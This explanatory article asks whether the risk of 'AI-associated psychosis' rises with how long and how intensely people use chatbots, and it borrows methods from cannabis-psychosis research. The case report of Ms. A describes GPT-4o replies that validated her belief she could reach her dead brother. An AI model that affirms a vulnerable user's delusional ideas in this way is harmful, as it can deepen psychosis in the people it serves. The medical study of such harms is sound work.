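# Does the risk of psychological harm rise with the length and intensity of chatbot use?

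## What is being asked, and what would count as an answer?

Some psychiatrists use the term "AI-associated psychosis" for psychotic symptoms, mostly delusions, that appear or worsen alongside the use of a chatbot such as ChatGPT. It is not a diagnosis, and it does not imply that either the chatbot use or the symptoms caused the other. Many published accounts involve long and intense use, with conversations that ran through the night or for weeks, so clinicians have begun to ask whether the risk rises with the amount of use, as the risk of lung cancer rises with the number of cigarettes smoked.

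*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the first cases to reach a medical journal, that of Ms. A, a 26-year-old woman treated at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). She had a history of depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, and took an antidepressant and a stimulant, but she had never had psychosis or mania. She worked in medicine and understood how language models work. After a spell on call that left her with a "36-hour sleep deficit", she began using GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. Some of her queries were mundane, but in others she tried to find out whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. Through another sleepless night she typed in details about him and asked for "magical realism energy". The replies included a warning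 that a "full consciousness download" was impossible, but also a long list of traces he had left online, a mention of "digital resurrection tools", and the lines "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could communicate with her brother.

The delusions cleared with antipsychotic medication, and she went home after seven days. Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant. She resumed long conversations with ChatGPT, which now ran on GPT-5 and which she found "much harder to manipulate". Three months later, after air travel had reduced her sleep, the delusions came back and she spent three more days in hospital.

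Pierre and colleagues concluded from the chat logs that the chatbot had helped to form the delusions in her first episode. The delusions in the second arose largely without its encouragement, which fits a more coincidental role. Sleep loss and a stimulant preceded both episodes, so the chatbot's effect cannot be separated from theirs. The case report describes her use as "immersive" but gives no hours or message counts, so we cannot tell whether she used the chatbot more before one admission than before the other.

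In *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, Karthik Sarma, one of the psychiatrists who wrote up the case, told López González that heavy chatbot use could be related to psychosis in three ways. Heavy use may be a symptom. Sarma has a patient who takes a lot of showers when becoming manic, but the showers do not cause the mania. Heavy use may also be a trigger, bringing on psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well. Or it may worsen an illness that is already developing, so that the person falls ill sooner or more severely.

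These possibilities differ in what would have happened to the same person with less chatbot use. If heavy use is only a symptom, the illness would have been the same. If heavy use triggered the illness, the person would not have become ill. If heavy use made the illness worse, it would otherwise have come later or been milder. *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality* (Höfler, 2005) similarly defines a causal effect as the difference between a person's outcome with an exposure and the outcome the same person would have had without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes, so researchers compare groups of people, and the groups may differ in much more than their chatbot use.

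In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, from autumn 2026, Sarma said chatbots are unlikely to trigger psychosis in people with no underlying vulnerability, though he added that "we don't know for sure". John Torous, a psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School, had expected a wave of such patients in his clinic and did not get one. He told the Harvard Gazette, in *What to make of 'AI psychosis'?*, that chatbots very rarely set off a first psychosis and seem more often to amplify existing delusions. Amplification is also a harm and could grow with use, so a dose–response relationship could exist even if no chatbot ever made a healthy person psychotic.

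### Where the question came from

Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University, raised the concern in an editorial in August 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT appeared. Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* quotes him describing it as a "gut feeling" from trying the chatbots himself. There were no verified cases at the time. PsyPost's *ChatGPT psychosis* reports that he wrote imagined examples, such as a user who believes that a foreign intelligence agency is spying through the chatbot.

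By the summer of 2025, users' relatives were writing to him and newspapers had reported cases, some of them fatal. In a second editorial, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions* (2025), he called for clinical case reports, interviews with patients, and experiments. He said he was "quite certain" of a causal relationship but thought his opinion "quite uninteresting" until somebody had tested it.

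The UCSF case report followed later that year, as did *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”* by Hudon and Stip, two psychiatrists in Montreal. They called for studies that follow users over time and quantify the dose–response relationship between AI exposure and psychotic symptoms. They suggested measuring daily hours of use, the frequency of night-time use and the emotional intensity of conversations. They also proposed testing whether the same amount of use does more harm to people with earlier trauma, disturbed sleep or a tendency to unusual beliefs. Much of the early literature was similarly theoretical. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026) found seven articles on psychosis. Six were conceptual, and the seventh tested chatbots on written scenarios.

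### Psychosis and the period before it

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality. The standard American diagnostic manual, as Hudon and Stip summarise it, requires at least one of delusions, hallucinations and disorganised speech. A delusion is a false belief that a person holds firmly against clear evidence. Ms. A's delusion was her conviction that she could talk to her brother, not her wish to hear from him. Psychosis occurs in schizophrenia, in mania, after some drugs, and in brief episodes that clear completely. Pierre and colleagues thought Ms. A's psychosis was either a brief episode or part of a mania.

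A first episode often follows a prodrome, a period of milder symptoms and declining functioning. *Intensity of Psychoactive Substance Use Affects the Occurrence of Prodromal Symptoms* reports that up to two thirds of cases have one. In *Can We Detect the Undetected?*, a study of health records, the prodrome lasted 18 to 19 months on average, with a median of about a year. In another such study, *A transdiagnostic prodrome for severe mental disorders*, the median was two years. This makes it hard to tell whether chatbot use came before the illness. Someone who starts using a chatbot in March and enters hospital in September may have started to become ill the year before. Prodromal symptoms also predict illness poorly, since only about a quarter of people who have them develop psychosis within three years.

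First episodes of psychosis cluster in early adulthood. *Age at onset of mental disorders worldwide* (Solmi, Radua and colleagues, 2021) pooled 192 studies covering 708,561 people and found that the onset of psychotic disorders peaks at 20.5 years, with about 12% beginning before 18 and 48% before 25. A leading explanation, at least for schizophrenia, is that the adolescent brain's pruning of surplus connections between nerve cells (synapses) can go wrong. Irwin Feinberg proposed the idea in 1982. In a later version, described in *The synaptic hypothesis of schizophrenia version III*, the brain prunes too much in the prefrontal cortex and too little in deeper regions. Brain scans and autopsies suggest that patients lose connections faster, but researchers still struggle to follow individual synapses in living people, according to *A vicious cycle of microglial dysfunction*.

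Users' ages matter whatever the biology. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, many of them in their late teens and twenties, and some would have a first episode in any given month even if chatbots had no effect.

### Four outcomes that people call harm

Reports of chatbot harm group together several outcomes with different causes and very different frequencies, including psychotic symptoms, suicidal crises, emotional dependence and loneliness. A suicidal crisis, in which someone is in immediate danger of acting on suicidal thoughts, can occur in a depressed person who has no delusions. Sarma's group at UCSF, which is developing a screening questionnaire, calls emotional dependence "relational dependence" and asks whether people prefer the chatbot's company to that of family and friends, or feel that it understands them better than anyone. Loneliness is distress at a lack of company,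 and it can lead people to use chatbots as well as result from using them.

Psychosis is by far the hardest of these to study because it is so rare. *The Age of Onset of Schizophrenia Spectrum Disorders*, a review by Miettunen, Immonen and colleagues (2018), puts the rate of new cases in the peak decade, ages 20 to 29, at 4.15 per 10,000 men and 1.71 per 10,000 women a year. Researchers who followed 1,000 men in their twenties for a year would expect, on average, less than half a case. They could give the same men a loneliness questionnaire every week and detect quite small changes. Evidence on loneliness will therefore accumulate faster, but a finding that heavy users are lonelier cannot be used to estimate their risk of psychosis.

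### Exposure, dose and the odds ratio

Epidemiologists use "exposure" for contact with a suspected cause and "dose" for the amount of it, in a stated unit such as cigarettes per day, milligrams of a drug, or the minutes or messages in a conversation. In a dose–response relationship, the risk or severity of an outcome changes with the dose.

The usual measure of association in this field is the odds ratio. The table uses invented numbers for 20,000 chatbot users over a fixed period.

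| | Developed psychosis | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 42 | 9,958 | 10,000 |
| Light users | 14 | 9,986 | 10,000 |

The odds of psychosis are 42 ÷ 9,958, or 0.00422, among heavy users and 14 ÷ 9,986, or 0.00140, among light users. The odds ratio is therefore 3.01, where 1 would mean no difference. The risks are 0.42% and 0.14%, so the risk ratio is exactly 3. The two ratios stay close as long as the outcome is rare, below about 10% according to *Measures of frequency and effect in clinical research*. This is useful because many studies start with a group of patients and compare their past exposure with that of healthy people, which gives an odds ratio but no direct estimate of risk.

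Heavy users can have an odds ratio of 3 for psychosis compared with light users even if chatbots have no effect. Suppose that people who sleep badly have a 0.5% risk of psychosis, against 0.1% for everyone else, and that 8,000 of 10,000 heavy users sleep badly but only 1,000 of 10,000 light users do. The heavy users will then have 40 cases among the bad sleepers and 2 among the rest, for a total of 42. The light users will have 5 and 9, for a total of 14. The difference comes entirely from sleep. This is called confounding, where a third factor, in this case bad sleep, raises both chatbot use and the risk of psychosis. Comparing heavy and light users who sleep equally badly removes this effect, and the odds ratio in this example falls to 1.

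Ms. A first lost sleep to her job and then stayed up another night using the chatbot. The sleep she lost to work is a confounder, but losing sleep to the chatbot is one way chatbot use might do harm, and a study that adjusted for it would remove part of a real effect. To tell the two apart, researchers need to know whether the sleep loss or the chatbot use came first each night.

The other main threat is reverse causation, in which the outcome, or its early stage, leads to the exposure. A person in a prodrome who sleeps little, avoids friends and has strange ideas to discuss may well spend more time with a chatbot. This is Sarma's "symptom" possibility.

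### Why a gradient counts as evidence, and why it is not proof

The English statistician Austin Bradford Hill (1965), in *The Environment and Disease*, listed nine things to consider before calling an association causal. The fifth was a "biological gradient", his term for a dose–response curve. His example was lung cancer among British doctors. Each year it killed 0.07 per 1,000 non-smokers, 0.57 of those who smoked 1 to 14 cigarettes a day, 1.39 of those who smoked 15 to 24, and 2.27 of those who smoked 25 or more. If smoking causes lung cancer, this increase is simple to explain. Any other explanation needs some other factor that rose in line with the doctors' smoking, and Hill argued that such a factor ought to be easy to detect.

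Sometimes such a factor does exist. Suppose the invented example also had a middle group of 10,000 moderate users, 4,500 of whom sleep badly. At the same risks, the three groups would have 14, 28 and 42 cases, a straight-line gradient even though the exposure has no effect. Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing causality in epidemiology*, make the same point with alcohol and tuberculosis, where overcrowding could cause both. They conclude that a gradient may be weaker evidence than most people think because it "can easily arise from confounding". Reverse causation can also produce a gradient, if people use chatbots more as they become more ill.

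Chatbots could cause psychological harm even if studies found that risk did not rise with use. Some exposures, such as allergens, act only above a threshold, and *Applying the Bradford Hill criteria in the 21st century* notes that most dose–response curves are not straight lines. If chatbots harmed only a small, vulnerable group, a curve averaged over all users could look flat.

Hill held that none of his nine considerations could settle a case and that none was indispensable. He thought the decisive question was whether changing the exposure changes how often the illness occurs. To give a persuasive answer for chatbots, researchers would need to measure how long and how intensely people used them before their first symptoms, show that harm rises with use among people of similar vulnerability, and find some evidence that harm changes when people cut their use or the chatbot changes.

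### Why compare chatbots with cannabis?

Researchers have spent decades studying a similar problem, the link between cannabis and psychosis. Cannabis use is common, psychosis is rare, and most people who use the drug never become psychotic. The two problems also tend to begin at similar ages. Solmi and colleagues put the peak onset of cannabis use disorder at 19.5 years, a year before that of psychotic disorders. The drug may bring on symptoms, and people with early symptoms may turn to the drug. Heavier use is associated with more psychosis, and the methods researchers used to test other explanations for that link can be applied fairly well to chatbots.

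They carry over less well in one respect. A given joint contains the same amount of THC, the main intoxicating compound in cannabis, whoever smokes it, but a chatbot's replies depend on what the user types. When Ms. A asked for magical realism, the chatbot provided it. Torous draws a similar contrast with television, which often features in delusions: a psychiatrist can truthfully tell a patient that the television is not talking to them, whereas a chatbot "really does talk to you". The strength of the exposure therefore depends partly on the user's state of mind, which researchers want to treat as the outcome. Two people may each send 500 messages in a week, one about tax returns and the other about a dead brother, and their doses would be the same if measured by message count.

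## How did researchers show that heavier cannabis use goes with more psychosis?

The first large study of cannabis and schizophrenia measured dose by the number of times people had used cannabis. In 1969 and 1970 the Swedish army questioned about 50,000 conscripts, most of them 18 years old, about their upbringing, behaviour and drug use. The possible answers for cannabis use were never, once, 2 to 4 times, 5 to 10 times, 11 to 50 times and more than 50 times, according to *Cannabis, Psychosis, and Mortality*. Everyone in Sweden has a personal identity number, so researchers could look for the same men in hospital registers decades later. *Cannabis and Schizophrenia* (Andréasson, Engström and colleagues, 1987) reported 246 cases of schizophrenia among 45,570 men after 15 years. *Self reported cannabis use as a risk factor for schizophrenia* (Zammit, Allebeck and colleagues, 2002) reported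 362 cases in the cohort after 27 years.

The table gives the risk of schizophrenia relative to men who had never used cannabis. The figure for any use comes from a summary in *Legalized Cannabis in Colorado Emergency Departments*. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well.

| Follow-up | Cannabis use by age 18 | Crude | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
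| 15 years | Any | 2.4 (1.8–3.3) | – |
| 15 years | More than 50 times | 6.0 (4.0–8.9) | 2.3 (1.0–5.3) |
| 27 years | More than 50 times | 6.7 (4.5–10.0) | 3.1 (1.7–5.5) |

The crude figures don't account for other differences between heavy users and non-users. More than half of the men in the heaviest-use category already had a psychiatric diagnosis other than psychosis when they entered the army. If such men are more likely to develop schizophrenia regardless of cannabis use, their diagnoses confound the comparison, as bad sleep did in the invented example of chatbot users. When the researchers adjusted for these diagnoses, the ratio in the first follow-up fell from 6.0 to 2.3.

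Sometimes adjustment removes an association entirely. In the same cohort, heavy users were 2.8 times as likely as non-users to die within 15 years, but *Cannabis and mortality among young men* (1990) found no excess risk after adjusting for social background. Adjustment can also remove part of a real effect. Cannabis may have helped to cause some of the diagnoses that men already had at 18, so adjusting for those diagnoses could hide some of the harm it did, just as adjusting for the sleep Ms. A lost to the chatbot could hide some of the chatbot's effect.

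Zammit and colleagues adjusted for more differences, including IQ, disturbed behaviour, smoking, social integration and growing up in a city, and still found a ratio of 3.1. Even so, only about 3% of the heavy users in the first follow-up developed schizophrenia.

### Pooling studies that counted differently

Later researchers measured cannabis use in other ways, such as by days of use per week or by whether people met the criteria for dependence. In 2016 Marconi, Di Forti and colleagues put these measures on one scale in a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies. They reviewed 18 studies, and higher use went with higher risk in all of them (van der Steur, Batalla and Bossong, 2020, *Factors Moderating the Association between Cannabis Use and Psychosis Risk*). The pooled estimate came from ten of the studies, with 66,816 participants (Sideli, Trotta and colleagues, 2020, *Adverse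 effects of heavy cannabis use*). The odds ratio for the heaviest users compared with non-users was 3.9, with a 95% interval of 2.84 to 5.34.

*The Maudsley environmental risk score for psychosis* (Vassos, Sham and colleagues, 2020) explains that the meta-analysis treated risk as a continuous function of exposure. The method places each study's categories of use on a scale from 0 for no use to 1 for the heaviest use. It assumes that the logarithm of the odds of psychosis rises in a straight line along this scale, and it pools the slopes from the different studies. A slope of 1.36 gives an odds ratio of e^1.36, or 3.9, for the heaviest use compared with none.

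Robinson, Ali and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-thresholds for the association between frequency of cannabis use and the development*, quote an odds ratio of 1.97 for moderate users from the same meta-analysis, with an interval of 1.68 to 2.31. These three figures are the square roots of 3.9, 2.84 and 5.34. A straight line gives exactly these values halfway up the scale, so the 1.97 seems to come from the same line and not from separate evidence about moderate users. A straight line also cannot reveal a threshold. If only daily use did harm, the line would still show some extra risk for people who smoked once a month.

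The 3.9 is hard to interpret for two other reasons. It is an unadjusted odds ratio, and adjustment would probably reduce it, as it did in Sweden. The heaviest users in one study may also have used far less cannabis than those in another. The top category for Swedish conscripts was more than 50 uses in a lifetime, which a daily user would reach within two months.

### Daily use and strong cannabis

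Di Forti, Quattrone and colleagues (2019), in *The contribution of cannabis use to variation in the incidence of psychotic disorder*, avoided the problem by asking everyone the same questions. Between 2010 and 2015 they gathered data from 901 patients with a first episode of psychosis and 1,237 people representative of the local populations, in ten places in Europe and one in Brazil. They asked how often each person had used cannabis during their most consistent period of use, what type they had used, when they had started and how much they had spent on it.

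The crude odds ratios below already allow for age, gender and ethnicity. The adjusted ones also allow for education, employment, tobacco and other drugs.

| Measure of cannabis use | Crude odds ratio | Adjusted odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Ever used | 2.45 | 1.3 (1.1–1.6) |
| First used at 15 or younger | 3.9 | 1.6 (1.1–2.1) |
| Used more than once a week | 2.5 | 1.4 (1.0–2.0) |
| Used daily | 6.2 | 3.2 (2.2–4.1) |
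| Spent at least €20 a week | 5.6 | 2.5 (1.6–3.8) |
| Used low-potency types | 2.0 | 1.1 (0.9–1.5) |
| Used high-potency types | 3.2 | 1.6 (1.2–2.2) |

Daily use had the strongest association with psychosis. Of the patients, 29.5% had used cannabis daily, against 6.8% of the comparison group. Higher spending on cannabis was also associated with psychosis, but its odds ratio fell from 2.5 to 1.3 once the analysis included daily use and the type of cannabis. The amount people spent mostly reflected how often they smoked and how strong the product was.

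The study is less informative about infrequent users because its frequency table combines occasional users and people who had never used cannabis into one comparison group. In *Cannabis, cannabinoids and health*, Hoch, Volkow and colleagues (2024) interpret the study as showing no association between using cannabis less than once a week and psychotic disorders, apart from short-lived psychoses that can follow even a first strong dose.

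Robinson and colleagues looked for such a threshold in ten studies, including this one. They grouped participants by how often they used cannabis: not at all, yearly (1 to 11 days a year), monthly (1 to 3 days a month), weekly (1 to 4 days a week), and daily or near-daily (5 to 7 days a week). A curve fitted the data better than a straight line, in which each step up in frequency multiplied the risk by about 1.15 and even yearly users appeared to have a raised risk. The curve gave relative risks of 1.01 for yearly use, 1.10 for monthly, 1.35 for weekly and 1.76 for daily or near-daily use. The interval for monthly use ran from 0.97 to 1.25, so a small extra risk below weekly use remains possible.

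Robinson and colleagues' figure of 1.76 for daily use is well below Di Forti and colleagues' 3.2. Part of the gap may come from the way Robinson and colleagues converted odds ratios into relative risks. Their formula requires the incidence of psychosis among non-users. Psychosis is so rare in the general population that the conversion would leave 3.2 almost unchanged. But seven of their ten studies had recruited patients and healthy people separately, which makes psychosis look common. In Di Forti and colleagues' sample, about 32% of the people who had never used cannabis were patients. With that percentage, the formula would turn 3.2 into about 1.9. If Robinson and colleagues used incidences taken from the samples, their relative risks are too low, although the shape of their curve may still be informative.

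Di Forti and colleagues estimated the potency of the cannabis their participants had smoked without testing it. They asked participants for its everyday name, in any language, without mentioning potency. They then looked up the typical THC concentration for that type in European and national reports, and classed it as high-potency if the figure was 10% or more. The high-potency types included the Dutch Nederwiet (up to 22% THC) and Nederhasj (up to 67%), as well as skunk-like cannabis, which averaged 14% and made up 94% of the London street market. Herbal cannabis with less than 10% THC was still common in Italy, France and Spain.

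When the researchers combined potency with frequency, they found that daily users of high-potency cannabis had 4.8 times the odds of psychosis of people who had never used the drug (interval 2.5 to 6.3). Daily users of low-potency cannabis had 2.2 times the odds of people who had never used it (interval 1.4 to 3.6). The intervals overlap, so the difference between high-potency and low-potency cannabis is less certain than the two central figures suggest. The researchers also found no evidence that potency was more strongly associated with psychosis in daily users than in others.

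Inferring potency from a name produces errors, since one bag of skunk may be much stronger than another. If such errors were equally common among patients and healthy people, they would tend to hide a real effect of potency. Di Forti and colleagues thought that their 10% cut-off had probably led them to underestimate the effect. Strong cannabis was also sold mainly in certain cities, so the association between potency and psychosis could partly reflect where people lived. But the association also appeared within London, where the odds ratio for high-potency use was 2.4, and within Amsterdam, where it was 3.6.

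THC may not be the only ingredient that affects the risk. Sideli and colleagues describe an earlier London study in which daily users of high-potency cannabis had 5.4 times the odds of psychosis compared with people who had never used cannabis, but hash users had no extra risk. London hash at the time contained roughly equal amounts of THC and cannabidiol (CBD), which seems to counteract some of THC's effects. Di Forti and colleagues had reliable CBD figures for only two countries and left CBD out of their analysis.

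They also compared the 11 places. In London, where 11.7% of the comparison group had used cannabis daily, there were 45.7 new cases of psychosis per 100,000 people a year. In Bologna, daily use was 4.6% and the rate was 21.0. Across all 11 places, the correlation between daily use and the rate of psychosis was 0.8, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. This suggests a link, but the places differ in many other ways, and Bologna's percentage is based on three daily users out of 65 people.

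Comparisons over time are less clear. *Changes in cannabis potency and cannabis-related psychiatric harms* (2026) tracked the THC content of cannabis resin seized in Denmark over 23 years. Potency was not significantly associated with new cases of cannabis-induced psychosis, before or after adjusting for age and sex. An association appeared only when the analysis also adjusted for psychosis caused by other substances. It was strongest in the year potency was measured and lasted for up to four years. That adjustment may well be reasonable, since it could correct for changes in how readily doctors diagnose drug-induced psychosis. But a result that depends on it is weaker evidence than the comparison of individual users.

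### Counting milligrams of THC

Frequency and potency are both parts of a more direct measure, the amount of THC a person consumes. Researchers increasingly state it in standard THC units of 5 milligrams each, a measure that the US National Institutes of Health recommends. *Cannabis use patterns and perception of acute pain during brief abstinence* (2026) gives a formula for weekly milligrams:

grams per occasion × THC concentration × 1,000 × days of use per week

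Someone who smokes 0.3 grams of 15% cannabis on five days a week uses 225 milligrams of THC a week, or 45 units. Someone who smokes the same amount of 5% cannabis equally often uses 15 units, but a questionnaire on frequency would put both people in the same category.

In the largest study to use the units so far, Spinazzola, Degen and colleagues surveyed 3,389 current and former cannabis users in the London area (*Are reasons for first using cannabis associated with subsequent cannabis consumption*, 2025). The participants averaged 206 units a week, a little over a gram of pure THC. The median was 112, so a minority of very heavy users pulled up the average. Half of the participants used cannabis every day, and a question about frequency could not have distinguished the heavier daily users from the lighter ones.

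To check the measure, the researchers took blood from 88 participants. Weekly units correlated at 0.77 with the concentration of THC in the blood, compared with 0.63 for frequency alone. Units therefore track recent exposure better, but frequency still tracks it fairly well, and almost anyone can report it.

The more precise measure requires information that many users do not have. The London survey was missing about a quarter of its data on units, mainly because people gave ambiguous answers about how many grams they used, and the researchers estimated the missing values statistically. In the pain study, 20 of the 75 participants could not state the THC concentration of their product. One person interviewed for *Cannabis consumer responses to the concept of standard THC units* (2026) thought that some users take more than they want "because they don't know how to measure it".

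The London survey provides little evidence on whether units predict psychotic illness better than frequency does, because it excluded anyone diagnosed with a psychotic disorder. Its closest outcome was a score for paranoid thoughts, which are common in healthy people. Participants who had first tried cannabis to relieve anxiety, depression or experiences such as hearing voices had higher scores than the others, and adjusting for THC consumption made little difference. The survey measured everything at one time, so it cannot show whether the paranoid thoughts came before or after the heavy use.

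### Doses assigned in a laboratory

In all of these studies people chose their own dose. *Gone to Pot* (Radhakrishnan, Wilkinson and D'Souza, 2014) describes an experiment, published by D'Souza and colleagues in 2004, in which the researchers chose it. The experiment recruited 22 healthy adults and screened out people with a significant psychiatric disorder or a family history of one. The participants received a placebo, 2.5 milligrams or 5 milligrams of THC by injection into a vein. The doses were randomized, and neither the participants nor the staff knew which was being given.

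Both doses of THC raised scores on a standard scale of psychotic symptoms above those on placebo. Experiments of this kind have produced suspiciousness, paranoid and grandiose ideas, fragmented thinking and distorted perception. D'Souza and colleagues' participants also had trouble with attention and memory. Sideli and colleagues reviewed such experiments and report that the symptoms increase with the dose. The French psychiatrist Jacques-Joseph Moreau had already reported in 1845 that hashish could cause psychotic reactions that seemed to depend on the dose and usually lasted a few hours.

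Random assignment avoids two problems that the surveys could not. A participant's childhood, other drug use or early symptoms cannot explain why psychotic symptoms appear after THC and not after placebo, and the symptoms cannot have led the person to choose the drug. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that THC causes short-term psychotic symptoms. However, the dose is not always fully concealed, because participants who become intoxicated can often guess that they have not received a placebo.

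The experiment does not establish that cannabis causes schizophrenia or any other lasting illness. Such symptoms typically fade after about an hour, as the intoxication wears off, and a single injection in a hospital is very different from years of smoking. The screening also excluded the people most likely to develop a lasting psychosis. A trial that could settle the question would have to give vulnerable young people large doses of THC for years, which no ethics committee would allow, so researchers studying long-term illness have to rely on what people remember and report.

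### Weak points in the exposure data

Di Forti and colleagues asked patients who had recently become psychotic to describe cannabis use that could go back many years. Patients may search their memories for a cause more thoroughly than healthy people do, which would exaggerate the association. The researchers tried to limit this bias by not mentioning cannabis in their recruitment materials. Blood and urine tests could not replace the interviews because they detect only recent use. Studies that compared such tests with users' own accounts found that people report the frequency and type of their current cannabis use quite reliably, but did not test how well people remember their use from a decade ago.

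The Swedish conscripts described their cannabis use long before most of the diagnoses, so hindsight could not have affected their answers. But they had reason to hide their use, because the army was asking about an illegal drug and the questionnaires were not anonymous. If men hid it at the same rate whether or not they later became ill, the "never" group included some users, which would make cannabis look safer than it was. The army also asked only once, so the top category could include both a man who gave up cannabis at 19 and one who smoked it daily until 40.

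Radhakrishnan and colleagues wrote in 2014 that epidemiological studies had rarely taken the potency of cannabis into account. They report that average THC content in the United States rose from 3.4% in 1993 to 8.8% in 2008. Robinson and colleagues cite figures showing that in Europe it rose from 8.9% in 2008 to over 17% in 2017. Daily users in an old study may therefore have consumed less than half as much THC as daily users in a recent one, so an odds ratio from the 1990s may understate the risk of cannabis sold today.

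The categories are also coarse. "More than 50 times" covers both 51 occasions and 5,000, and "daily" covers both one weak joint in the evening and several strong ones. Asking only whether someone has ever used cannabis is even coarser, and asking whether someone has ever used a chatbot would have the same problem. In Di Forti and colleagues' study, 46% of the comparison group had tried cannabis, but most of them had never used it regularly. Grouping them with daily users therefore understated any extra risk the daily users faced.

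*Cannabis use and depression*, another study of the Swedish conscripts, shows how large this dilution can be. It reports cases of schizoaffective disorder, in which psychosis occurs together with depression or mania. There were 47 cases among the 39,978 men who had never used cannabis and 12 among the 5,109 who had, so the rate was about twice as high among users. But seven of those 12 cases were among the 855 men who had used it more than 50 times. The other 4,254 users had five cases, a rate of 0.12%, which is the same as among men who had never used cannabis, though the numbers are small.

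## How did they test whether psychosis leads to cannabis use instead?

Heavy cannabis use could be associated with psychosis without causing it. Hall (2023), in *Minimizing policy-biased appraisals of the evidence on cannabis and psychosis*, describes two ways this could happen. Under the self-medication hypothesis, people who are becoming ill use cannabis to relieve their symptoms, a form of reverse causation. Under the shared-vulnerability hypothesis, the same genes or childhood hardship make people more likely both to use cannabis heavily and to become psychotic, which is confounding. Either could produce the rising risks that researchers found in Sweden and across Europe, so they looked for comparisons that would turn out differently if cannabis itself caused psychosis.

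### Adjusting for earlier symptoms

If early symptoms lead people to cannabis, the association should shrink or vanish once researchers allow for those symptoms. Testing this requires a record of symptoms from before the participants used the drug. Researchers in Dunedin, New Zealand, had such a record because they had followed 1,037 people born in 1972 and 1973 and asked them five questions about psychotic symptoms at age 11. Among the 759 people with complete data, 94 had reported weak symptoms and 12 strong ones.

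*Cannabis use in adolescence and risk for adult psychosis* (Arseneault, Cannon and colleagues, 2002) compared participants' cannabis use at 15 and 18 with their mental health at 26. The 29 participants who had used cannabis at least three times by 15 had 4.50 times the odds of a schizophrenia-like illness at 26, compared with those who had used it at most twice by 18. Adjusting for symptoms at 11 reduced the odds ratio to 3.12, which was no longer statistically significant (confidence interval 0.73 to 13.29).

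Radhakrishnan and colleagues took this as a sign of possible reverse causation. Degenhardt, Hall and colleagues (2009), in *Should Burden of Disease Estimates Include Cannabis Use as a Risk Factor*, thought it probably reflected the small number of cases. The small numbers are certainly a problem, since only three of the 29 early users became ill and the interval ran from 1.11 to 18.21 even before adjustment. Scores for schizophrenia symptoms are more informative, because everyone had a score, whereas only 25 people had the illness. Early users scored 6.9 points higher than the comparison group on a scale from 0 to 58, and 6.6 points higher after adjustment, so symptoms at 11 explained very little of the difference at 26.

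Neuroscience News reports on a much larger American study, which avoids the problem of small numbers by following 463,396 adolescents from ages 13 to 17 up to age 26. Those who had used cannabis in the past year were more likely to develop serious psychiatric disorders, even after the researchers adjusted for earlier mental health conditions and other drug use. But a prodrome can last a year or more before diagnosis, and adjusting for recorded conditions would miss teenagers at that stage. A question about any use in the past year also cannot reveal a dose–response relationship.

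Other researchers excluded people with earlier symptoms. The Dutch study *Cannabis use predicts future psychotic symptoms, and vice versa* tested both directions. Among people with no earlier psychotic symptoms, cannabis users developed symptoms at 2.81 times the rate of non-users (interval 1.79 to 4.43). Among people who had never used cannabis, those with psychotic symptoms started using it at 1.70 times the rate of those without (interval 1.13 to 2.57).

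The researchers suggested that cannabis and psychotic symptoms may each lead to the other, or that a common vulnerability may lead to both, with either one appearing first. A cold, for example, can cause a sore throat and a cough in either order, and neither causes the other. Excluding people with earlier symptoms therefore deals with reverse causation better than it deals with confounding. It doesn't fully rule out reverse causation either, because a prodrome often starts with anxiety, depression or poor concentration, which questions about hearing voices would not detect.

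### Ignoring the cases that came soon after

Researchers can also set aside people who became ill soon after reporting their cannabis use, since they are the most likely to have been in a prodrome at the time. The 27-year follow-up of the Swedish conscripts split the cases at five years. Compared with men who had used no drugs, those who had used cannabis more than 50 times had an adjusted odds ratio for schizophrenia of 4.7 (interval 1.8 to 12.4) in the first five years and 2.5 (interval 1.2 to 5.1) after that.

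The heavy users also tended to become ill sooner. Thirteen of their 28 cases came in the first five years, compared with 47 of the 215 cases among men who had used no drugs. Some of the 13 may already have had early symptoms of psychosis when the army questioned them. The researchers preferred the explanation that many users gave up cannabis over the years, so their answers at 18 became a less accurate measure of their use. Cannabis may also bring forward an illness that would have come anyway. Sideli and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which patients who had used cannabis became ill about three years earlier, on average, than those who had not.

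All three explanations fit the drop from 4.7 to 2.5. The 2.5 itself is harder to attribute to a prodrome, because prodromes typically last a year or two. But a few men may have had much longer prodromes, and early vulnerability could still have led some men to both cannabis use and illness.

### Estimating both directions at once

With repeated measurements of the same people, researchers can estimate the two directions together. In a cross-lagged model, they predict each person's symptoms and cannabis use from both measures at the previous interview. In simplified form:

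symptoms at 16 = a × symptoms at 13 + b × cannabis use at 13

cannabis use at 16 = c × cannabis use at 13 + d × symptoms at 13

The terms with a and c account for people's tendency to stay much as they were. If b is above zero, cannabis users' symptoms increased more than their earlier symptoms would predict. If d is above zero, people with symptoms increased their cannabis use more than their earlier use would predict. If symptoms led to cannabis use but cannabis use did not lead to symptoms, d would be positive and b would be zero.

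In *Cannabis use and vulnerability for psychosis in early adolescence*, Griffith-Lendering, Wigman and colleagues (2013) fitted a model of this kind to data on 2,120 Dutch adolescents, interviewed at about 13, 16 and 19. They also adjusted for gender, alcohol use, tobacco use and mental illness in the family. Vulnerability to psychosis at 13 predicted cannabis use at 16, though the result was only just statistically significant. Vulnerability at 16 predicted use at 19 more clearly. Cannabis use also predicted later vulnerability. The researchers concluded that each probably causes the other, but an unmeasured factor such as bullying could make both b and d positive.

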